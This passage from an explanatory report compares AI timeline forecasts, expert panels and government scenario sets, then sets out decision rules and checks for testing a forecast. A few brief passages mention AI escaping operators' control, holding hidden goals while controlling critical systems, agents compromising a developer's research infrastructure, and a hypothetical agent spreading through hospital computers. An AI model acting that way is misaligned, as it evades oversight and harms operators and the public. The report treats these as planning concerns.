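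| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
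| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The institute's experts gave dates 20 years apart for two different questions, but experts and superforecasters who answered the same question about AGI differed by only three years. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines therefore comes from asking different questions.

Some of the disagreement between forecasts is real, though. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The institute's definition of AGI is similar in scope, but its experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Differences in definition seem too small to explain that gap.

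Part of the disagreement concerns whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher considered the argument for an intelligence explosion about as likely to be right as wrong. But the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of machines matching them at every task.

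### How combined forecasts have done

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

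The forecasts were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school mathematicians. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks. Across all four questions, the average chance they had given to what actually happened was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

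These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but machines removed 0.01 million. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

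The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's answer, but it didn't clearly beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. That rule had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Forecasters predicted AI benchmark results more accurately in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results. The website AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to match people at every task by 2030.

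| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
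| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even this group, which expected faster progress than almost anyone, underestimated revenue by nearly half. One reason is that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

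Experts again appear to have been too cautious about software in 2026. In the spring, the institute's panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

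Forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions did not share a particular long-range view. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. That result concerns risk, not AGI dates, but the 2025 survey had a similar result for dates. People who expected machines to match humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

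This makes sense if people disagree about what benchmarks mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. Epoch AI cites him to show how someone can expect scores to rise quickly while thinking that they reveal little about real work. Rising scores then can't be used to tell whether he or an optimist such as Lifland is right about AGI. A tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists may eventually help. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and experts at 9%.

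### When to trust an average

Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose that N forecasters each have a typical error of σ, and that ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If each of 100 forecasters is typically wrong by 10 years and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is typically wrong by one year. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 years, and adding another million forecasters would barely help.

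Forecasters' errors about AI are often correlated. Everyone in the 2022 tournament had finished forecasting by the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They all lacked the same evidence, so their four underestimates of AI were partly the same mistake. Similarly, the outdated revenue figure in the 2025 survey could mislead everyone who started from it.

The average forecast deserves more trust than one detailed argument when forecasters have different information, similar events have happened before and people have learned from their past mistakes. It is also a useful check on a long scenario, which may assume more uncertain steps than its writers notice. But one good argument can deserve more trust than the average if it contains evidence that the panel hasn't seen. For example, the institute's spring survey took place before METR published its findings about faster progress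 at Anthropic, so the survey's 2050 median doesn't take those findings into account.

An average forecast can hide a split within a panel. If half the panel expects AGI around 2030 and the other half around 2080, the mean date is 2055, which nobody on the panel considers likely. A government would do better to prepare for both possibilities than to plan for 2055. The experts' written explanations may therefore be more useful than the average, because they can show whether the experts disagree about how fast the technology is improving or about how much of a job it can take over.

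AI may soon make such panels cheap. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and he expects general models such as ChatGPT and Claude to do so by the end of the year. He says researchers still need to find out how well this skill transfers to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasting the date of AGI is harder still, because there is no record of similar events to learn from, and systems trained on much the same text could easily make the same mistake.

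## Scenarios written for policymakers

Two scenario sets written for governments in 2026 describe several possible futures. They are meant to help officials check whether a policy would work in each one. Unlike expert panels, they don't estimate when something will happen, and they give no probabilities. *AI 2027* instead tells one main story, which Kokotajlo and colleagues offer as their best guess. A set that includes both a plateau and superintelligence can hardly turn out wrong, so a fairer test is whether its range is wide enough and whether its futures differ in ways that matter for officials' decisions.

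### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths for AI. It is a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that does policy research for its members, but it doesn't state the OECD's official views. The main uncertainties are technical: whether larger models will keep getting better, whether training in step-by-step reasoning will help outside mathematics and coding, where answers are harder to check, and whether AI can learn new skills after its release. The paper also covers possible shortages of chips, data and electricity, and how much AI will help to build better AI.

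The OECD team built the scenarios by reviewing research up to October 2025, interviewing nine experts in computing and robotics, and extending METR's trends. A larger expert group then reviewed the drafts. The last column of the table gives the length of software task that AI would complete in half of its attempts.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
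| Progress stalls | Much the same as in 2025 | Speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising around 1960 | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined jobs | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional jobs on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip performance | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks | Cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 | More than a month |

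Each day here is 24 hours, so the 24 days in the third row equal 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

All four figures start from a task length of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. The stalled path has one more doubling. On the slowing path, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and on the accelerating path, each takes 10% less time. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027, and if each took 3% less, it would arrive in 2034. The original *AI 2027* timelines model used the same 10% reduction and was just as sensitive to it.

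Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variations in which some abilities advance faster than others. In one, AI plans and creates well but can't retain what it learns on the job. In another, it can do almost any work on a computer but is still clumsy with physical objects. A labour ministry would need different policies for each.

The paper assigns no likelihoods to the scenarios. The interviewed experts' expectations for 2030 mostly matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments that makes no policy recommendations, adopted the same four scenarios. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers, AI in the fastest scenario matches or surpasses people at remote work.

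The stall scenario's figure for 2030, a horizon of 4 hours, was already too low when the paper came out in February 2026. That month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the low end of its range was 5 hours. By spring, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, a third of the slowing scenario's 48 hours for 2030.

Hobbs and colleagues note that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. It would still be much more capable than it was in 2025. An official who assumes a stall means 2025-level AI would be planning for weaker tools than people already have.

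### Five British futures

The UK's Government Office for Science wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023, but its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* did not appear until April 2025. The office's staff chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most varied and informative.

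Fourteen months later, the Government Office for Science replaced these scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). By then, chatbots had become agents, investment had grown sharply, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had challenged the American lead. The new set keeps the method but varies six factors: AI's capability, who controls it and who can use it, security, adoption, job losses, and international cooperation.

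| Scenario | What AI can do | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Many digital tasks, but not open-ended ones | Losses mostly in junior roles | Defences generally keep up with attacks |
| Open Frontier | The same | Heavy layoffs in a few sectors | Attacks outpace defences |
| Augmented Growth | Most of what a remote worker does | Unemployment stays stable | AI mostly acts as intended |
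| Transformation Economy | The same, from 2029 | Unemployment reaches recession levels | AI is generally safe, but serious misuse continues |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Widespread losses | AI has hidden goals and controls critical systems |

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score. In the first, people continue to check most of the AI's work and companies use it to produce more. In the second, companies use it to replace staff, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. A finance ministry would care a great deal about that difference, which a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability does not cover.

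The office left out anything the UK government might do, so that departments can add a policy to each scenario and see what changes. It also declined to estimate likelihoods. Yet it states in its findings that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and even the lowest capability score represents AI substantially better than 2026's. The British set therefore has no equivalent of the OECD scenario in which progress stalls. Choosing which futures to include also means judging which ones are worth preparing for, even without estimating their likelihoods.

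The set also lacks a scenario as fast as some forecasts. Take-Off begins in 2029, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A department that wants to know whether it could cope if that forecast came true would have to start Take-Off about two years earlier.

Some of the new set also looks dated already. Open Frontier is the only slow scenario in which AI systems escape their operators' control and cause serious harm. Five weeks after the office published it, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This suggests that officials should plan for such incidents under other scenarios too, though it doesn't mean the rest of Open Frontier is coming true.

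### AI 2040: a plan instead of a prediction

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, released another long scenario, *AI 2040*. The launch post called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The term is adapted from nuclear deterrence and implies that each side could destroy the other's AI computing power.

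The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to slow down, and on each being able to check that the other has done so. If, for example, a secret project could gain a decisive lead in 12 months but inspectors needed 18 months to find it, neither government could safely sign, even if both wanted to slow down. The group has published supplements on verification and covert projects for this reason.

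The obvious objection to the plan is political. Semafor's *View* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Scott Alexander supports the plan, but in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, he asks what it would take for the arrival of advanced AI to rank with D-Day among America's finest hours, which is a lot to expect of a government. Two months later, President Trump disagreed even with Amodei's appeal for a slower pace.

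A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought much of the plan was too "out there" to persuade policymakers. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn it into something more compelling. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of the plan's authors conceded a gap near the end, when people should mostly be handing the remaining problems over to AI. The author said that making AI wise enough for this may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

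Semafor argues that the AI of mid-2026 was already good enough to support years of economic growth, if companies build the data centres to run it. If so, pausing AI development would sacrifice less growth than critics of a pause fear, though the companies racing to build the next model would still lose a great deal.

Larsen (2026) defends the scenario format in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. He argues that most rival proposals are too abstract for anyone to see their trade-offs, and that a plan is more likely to contain hidden contradictions if nobody has worked through it step by step. He would like to see competing plans in the same form. His argument is a good reason to write scenarios, but whoever writes one also decides how everyone in it reacts. Letting critics choose the Chinese government's responses would be a more demanding test of a plan. Someone who doubts that a deal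 will happen can still support research on verification, because no deal could work without verification.

### Deciding without agreeing on a date

Officials who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive may still agree on what to do. Suppose a ministry can spend 1 unit of money now on preparation. This would prevent losses of 10 if AI progress is fast, 3 if it is moderate and 0 if it is slow. All these numbers are invented. If the chance of fast progress is 5% and the chance of moderate progress 30%, the expected saving is

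0.05 × 10 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.65 × 0 = 1.4.

That is more than the cost of 1, so preparing is worthwhile even though slow progress is by far the most likely outcome. The other rows use different probabilities.

| Fast | Moderate | Slow | Expected saving | Result after paying 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 65% | 1.4 | Gain of 0.4 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.9 | Gain of 1.9 |
| 1% | 30% | 69% | 1.0 | Break even |
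| 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.8 | Loss of 0.2 |
| 1% | 10% | 89% | 0.4 | Loss of 0.6 |

An official who puts the chance of fast progress at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 5% should both prepare if they both accept a 30% chance of moderate progress. They don't need to settle whose date is right. People who consider such probabilities too unreliable for policy can still use the table, because they only need to judge whether the probability is above or below the break-even point.

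The cost and effectiveness of preparation are also open to dispute. With the probabilities in the first row, preparation is no longer worthwhile if it costs 1.5, or if it prevents only two thirds of the losses (a saving of 0.93). A debate about forecast dates can distract people from asking whether the proposed measure would work.

The ministry could also wait. Suppose that in a year it will know whether progress is fast, moderate or slow, and that preparing then would cost 2 but work just as well. It would spend the money only if progress turned out fast or moderate, for an expected gain of 0.05 × (10 − 2) + 0.30 × (3 − 2) = 0.7, compared with 0.4 from preparing now. But if fast progress would leave no time to prepare by then, waiting gains only the 0.3 from the moderate case, and the ministry should prepare now.

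### Signposts and how early they must come

To make waiting safe, officials can agree in advance on signposts, which are observable events linked to specific actions. Then they don't have to repeat the whole debate when one occurs. Each signpost has to come early enough for its action to take effect.

Suppose a new law takes 18 months and should be in force by the time AI can do a month of human work, about 167 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times in those 18 months, growing by a factor of about 23, so work on the law must begin when the horizon is about 7 hours. If the doubling time is seven months, work can begin at about 28 hours. The best models had passed 7 hours on METR's tasks by February 2026, so a government that expects the faster pace and trusts this measure should already have started.

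A signpost also needs a measurement that will still work when it is needed. METR's tracker is unreliable above 16 hours, so a trigger set at 50 hours might never go off, however capable AI became. A trigger based on released models will be late if companies use better ones internally for months before releasing them. It is safer to combine several kinds of evidence, as in these invented examples.

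| Signpost | Action | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes week-long real tasks four times in five in independent tests | Begin the slowest legal changes | Testers may not have access to the best models |
| Outside inspectors find that AI supplies most new research ideas at a leading company | Require continuous outside monitoring there | The company controls the evidence |
| Hiring of beginners falls much faster in exposed jobs than in others | Expand retraining and income support | Companies may be cutting costs for other reasons |
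| Scores on a fixed set of real tasks stay flat for 18 months | Postpone the most expensive measures | Progress may have shifted to other tasks |

The last signpost matters as much as the others because, without a condition for scaling back, a temporary precaution can continue for years after the reason for it has gone. The third signpost is there because the same technology can have very different effects on jobs, as the British scenarios illustrate.

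The scenarios also need regular revision. appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* looks 36 months ahead, and its table of contents lists a chapter on updates, with an expert panel and triggers for revising the projections. Such planning is useful because scenarios can become outdated before they are published, and the first British set took about two years to publish.

### The cost of acting too early

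In the first row of the preparation table, the money is wasted 65% of the time, so a minister who makes the right decision will probably look foolish afterwards. The decision is still sensible, just as it is sensible to insure a house that never burns down. But a wrong early date can do harm beyond the wasted money. If a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, and this does damage worth 0.7, the expected damage is 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.46, which turns the gain of 0.4 into a small loss.

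The harm from acting on a wrong forecast also depends on whether the government can reverse its decision. Suppose it closes half its training places for accountants because it expects AI to do their work by 2028. If that happens ten years later than expected, the country will have a shortage of accountants that takes years to fix. Better protection against cyberattacks, or more technical experts in government, would be useful even if AI progressed slowly. It makes sense to take such steps first and to require stronger evidence for steps that are hard to undo.

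### What tabletop exercises can show

Officials can also rehearse in tabletop exercises like those the AI Futures Project ran for *AI 2027*. The group drew on such exercises again for *AI 2040*, so they have at least given scenario writers material.

That doesn't establish that officials who play make better decisions later, and neither does popularity. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and that demand for them is regular, which suggests that officials find them useful but not that their policies improved. A government could test for improvement by asking some teams to take part in an exercise and others only to read the scenario, then having reviewers compare the teams' plans without knowing which team wrote which. This would still not show how well the plans work in a crisis.

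An exercise also can't show how likely its events are. If the players start a war in three games out of ten, this may reflect the roles they received, the time pressure or the lack of real casualties. The organiser has usually decided the speed of AI progress before the game begins, so the result can't be evidence for a forecast date.

An exercise can expose a gap in a plan. Suppose a ministry runs one in which an AI agent is spreading through hospital computers, and after an hour the players still haven't worked out who has the authority to disconnect the machines. The ministry now knows it has to settle this, whether it expects such an incident in 2027 or 2040.

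## What the forecasts have in common and where they differ

The main forecasts since 2021 differ in purpose as much as in their dates.

| Case | Purpose | Milestone | Main inputs | Assumption that carries the result | Probabilities? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | Predict | State of AI each year to 2026 | 2021 technology and judgement | Each year's advances lead to the next | No | Compare each year with events |
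| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Predict | AI does an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Trends in computation and algorithms | Equal growth in effective compute brings equal gains in ability | No | Spending, electricity, and AI's research ability in 2027 |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Predict and start a debate | Superhuman coder, then superintelligence | Judgement, time horizons, tabletop games | AI research speeds itself up | Only in the supporting research | Pace of events against the story |
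| AI Futures Project updates (2025–26) | Date the milestones | Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher | Time horizons, uplift, revenue | AI's help with research keeps growing exponentially | Yes | Who supplies research ideas in 2027 |
| *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) | Predict a median outcome | No strong AGI within a decade | History of technology, data on adoption | Adoption and real-world feedback limit the pace | No | Whether strong AGI arrives by 2035 |
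| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Combine expert opinion | Eight-hour software tasks, AGI | Experts' and superforecasters' judgement | Individual errors largely cancel out | Yes | Short-range questions |
| AI Impacts surveys | Combine researchers' opinions | Machines do every task or occupation | Published researchers' judgement | Researchers read the questions as intended | Yes | Mostly after 2040 |
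| Metaculus | Keep a running forecast | Two sets of tests for general AI | Forecasts from anyone who takes part | Passing the tests shows general ability | Yes | The tests themselves |
| OECD trajectories (2026) | Help governments plan | AI's abilities in 2030 | Time horizons, research review, experts | The four paths cover the likely range | No | Task lengths against each path |
| British scenarios (2026) | Help departments plan | Five futures for 2030 | Six uncertain factors | Those factors are the ones that matter | No | Jobs, security and ability by 2030 |
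| *AI 2040* (2026) | Recommend a plan | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | Judgement, tabletop games | The US and China can verify a deal | Not a prediction | Progress on verification |

*AI 2027*, the later updates and the OECD paths all draw on METR's time horizons, so if METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, all three are wrong in the same direction.

The forecasts with early dates will also come true only if there are no bad surprises. The blog Second Thoughts argues that surprises are more likely to delay an efficiently planned, complicated project than to speed it up. It cites the Google engineer Jeff Dean, who has said that a large computing system generally needs a redesign each time it grows a hundredfold. A takeoff in which research runs 2,500 times faster would probably run into many such problems. But AI has also progressed faster than expected. Cotra's forecast for 2026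 looked too cautious within two months, and expert panels have repeatedly underestimated test scores.

### Four assumptions behind the dates

When forecasters do mean the same milestone, most of the remaining difference comes from four assumptions.

*AI 2027*, the updates that extend time horizons, the OECD's faster paths and Aschenbrenner's step from passing exams to doing a job all depend on test results carrying over to real work. Narayanan, Kapoor and Naam doubt that they do. Second Thoughts gives the example of radiology, where models have long beaten the average radiologist at a range of image analysis tasks but can't yet do a radiologist's job. Lifland expects the skills that AI learns on large coding projects to carry over to less tidy jobs. If he is wrong, developers will find it harder to automate AI research, and will then have more work to do in every other field. A constant gap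 between tests and real work would only delay the predicted progress, by about 20 months for the gap Naam calculated for OpenAI, but a widening gap could delay it indefinitely.

*AI 2027* and its updates rely on the idea that AI-assisted research compounds, with each improvement helping to produce the next. *AI 2040* describes a plan to keep this from happening too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world feedback to limit it, and most researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought a jump to vastly superhuman AI within two years was unlikely. In the original *AI 2027* model, accounting for AI's help with research moved Lifland's date nearly three years earlier if doubling times stayed steady.

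Second Thoughts questions how the process would start. If AI did 80% of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take a fifth of the time. But research also needs chips and data, so making progress five times faster would require AI to do more than 80% of the work, or to choose experiments better than experts do. Developers would have to build such an AI without much help from AI. METR's November findings weaken this objection, because they suggest AI was already giving substantial help.

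The forecasts differ less about computing power and spending before 2028 than after it. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both expect rapid growth for a few years and slower growth later, while the OECD treats shortages of chips, data and electricity as open questions. Slower growth in chips and staff added only about a year to the AI Futures Model's date. The slowdown matters much more to someone who expects the milestone in the 2030s, because the spending that drove earlier progress may no longer be growing quickly by then.

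The last assumption is whether AI's ability or its adoption sets the pace. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* assume it is ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor assume it is adoption. The British scenarios vary the two separately. The AI Impacts surveys asked only about ability, so their dates aren't forecasts of when people would lose their jobs. Two forecasters could agree that AI will be able to do an accountant's job in 2032 and still disagree by 30 years about when most accountants will have stopped doing it.

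These assumptions affect one another. If success on tests doesn't carry over to real work, for example, AI will also help less with research, and any compounding of progress will start later.

### Multiplying the steps

If a forecast depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With ten such steps, it is about 11%. A sceptic can therefore make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

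The multiplication is correct only if the probability of each step assumes that all the earlier steps have already succeeded. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that AI picks up general skills easily. If it does, each of five steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has only a 35% chance. Taken alone, each step still has an 80% chance (0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35%). But the chance that all five succeed is

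0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.58.

That is 58% instead of 33%. The first success is evidence that AI picks up general skills easily, so it raises the chance of the second step from 80% to 88%.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the mistake with Donald Trump's first campaign for the Republican nomination. By the statistician Nate Silver's reasoning, Trump would have had only a 25% chance of passing the last two stages even after passing the first four. But passing four stages would have shown that he was a stronger candidate than the forecaster thought. The low estimate might still have been reasonable at the start, according to Arbital. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that even people who know the rule find it hard to change their estimates enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.

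Dependence between steps can also lower the total probability, because success at one step can make the next less likely. For example, rapid progress in 2027 might frighten governments into stopping development.

The 33% also covers only one route to the outcome. If AI still had a 20% chance of getting there another way after that route failed, the total would be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 46%. Some events in a scenario aren't necessary for the outcome. Including the theft of Agent-2 makes the full story of *AI 2027* less likely, but OpenBrain could build superintelligence without the theft.

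Optimists can make the opposite mistake. Someone who lists five routes to AGI, gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent gets a 67% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.8⁵). But if all five depend on companies being able to buy enough chips, a shortage would make them all fail, and the true chance could be close to 20%.

### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less likely, but often makes it more convincing. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend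 relations.

The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The two together can't be likelier than the suspension alone, because the suspension has to happen in both cases. Similarly, adding a sharp rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the average estimate from 0.22% to 0.36%.

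No participant rated both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves directly. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger the first had overlooked. That explanation doesn't work for another of their experiments, in which each student compared both statements. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% of another group made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and then don't allow enough for the chance that the cause never happens.

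Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes a later challenge from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. This may help with heart attacks, which researchers can count in a survey, but it is harder to apply to the first arrival of superintelligence, which can happen only once.

### What scenario exercises do to forecasters

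Imagining several futures, which consultants often recommend as a cure for overconfidence, can make forecasts less consistent. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the exercise on political experts, who worked through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for Japan's economy. According to Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

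Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Yet the scenario exercise reduced accuracy most among foxes who specialised in the topic, because they took each new possibility seriously. LeCompte writes, in a review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, that the effect was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that more detail increased it. LeCompte describes the evidence that such exercises reduce accuracy as limited.

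A later experiment, which Tetlock co-authored, had a more encouraging result. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament in which, during the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to no training or to a course of about 45 minutes in either scenarios or probability. The scenario course taught people to consider more possible futures, but also warned them not to predict too much change or give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. People who took it forecast better than those with no training, and people who took the probability course did better still.

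The two results are compatible, since the course taught people to avoid the errors Tetlock had found earlier. But the tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts of events several years ahead.

Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, so that their first estimate distorts all their later ones. An official who has read only *AI 2027* may start from its dates and adjust too little. The OECD and British sets of scenarios reduce that risk, although Tetlock's experts overrated the likelihood of several futures at once.

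### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, which has cut consumer spending. Unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026). The essay therefore assumes that companies will adopt AI almost as fast as its abilities allow. Its opening, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

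American shares fell sharply on Monday, with the Dow Jones index losing more than 800 points. DePorre (2026) called the essay the primary reason. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reported that IBM fell 13% and that many of the companies named in the essay also fell heavily. But another column in TheStreet Pro noted that most of the day's financial coverage blamed President Trump's efforts to keep his tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more cautious, saying the week's fall "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

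Even if the essay did move the market, that wouldn't prove that investors mistook a story for a forecast. Some may have learned of a risk they hadn't considered, and others may have sold because they expected other people to sell. We can't tell from a fall in share prices why investors sold, and the fall isn't evidence that the scenario will come true.

### The case for telling stories

Tversky and Kahneman objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, but they thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) cites the futurist Herman Kahn, who said that scenarios could give planners "ersatz experience" of events with no clear precedent, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. But people may not act on that experience. Axios notes that many reports and war games had warned of a pandemic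 before COVID-19.

Writing a detailed story can also expose gaps, as the *AI 2027* team found when it couldn't make a longer slowdown believable. Someone who only called for a slowdown could have missed that problem. *AI 2040* was a later attempt to solve it, and its critics could say which steps they found implausible.

Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as a whole but easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the first part of *AI 2027* within a year of publication, and others could dispute their grading line by line. Narayanan and Kapoor avoided the risks of a detailed scenario by not writing one, so *AI as Normal Technology* makes far fewer claims that anyone can test before 2035.

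## How a non-specialist can test a forecast

People who have never trained an AI model can still find many of the faults in an AI forecast. Unclear definitions, missing probabilities and sums that don't give the stated date all show up on a careful reading, and it helps to look for them in a fixed order:

1. Restate the event so that people who disagree about it would accept the same result.
2. Find the probability, the date and the conditions.
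3. Find the two or three inputs that carry the result.
4. Change those inputs and see how far the date moves.
5. Compare the result with forecasts from people who used other methods.
6. Ask who gains if readers believe the forecast, and who can see the evidence.
7. Read the author's earlier predictions.
8. Write down what would change your mind.

A claim in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, makes a good exercise: "In 2027, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks."

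### From a sentence to a question

Several words in that sentence need a definition before anyone can judge it. "Weeks" could mean two or ten. "A person" could be an engineer who has worked on the project for years or a contractor on her first day. "Capable of" could mean succeeding once, half the time or almost always. Favaro and Clark wrote of tasks that AI can "reliably complete", but they explained in a footnote that the figures refer to 50% success, a rate few employers would call reliable.

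The figures are METR's time horizons, so their meaning depends partly on METR's definitions. Fox explains the measure in non-technical terms in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average but were new to the task, like a recent hire or a freelancer. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

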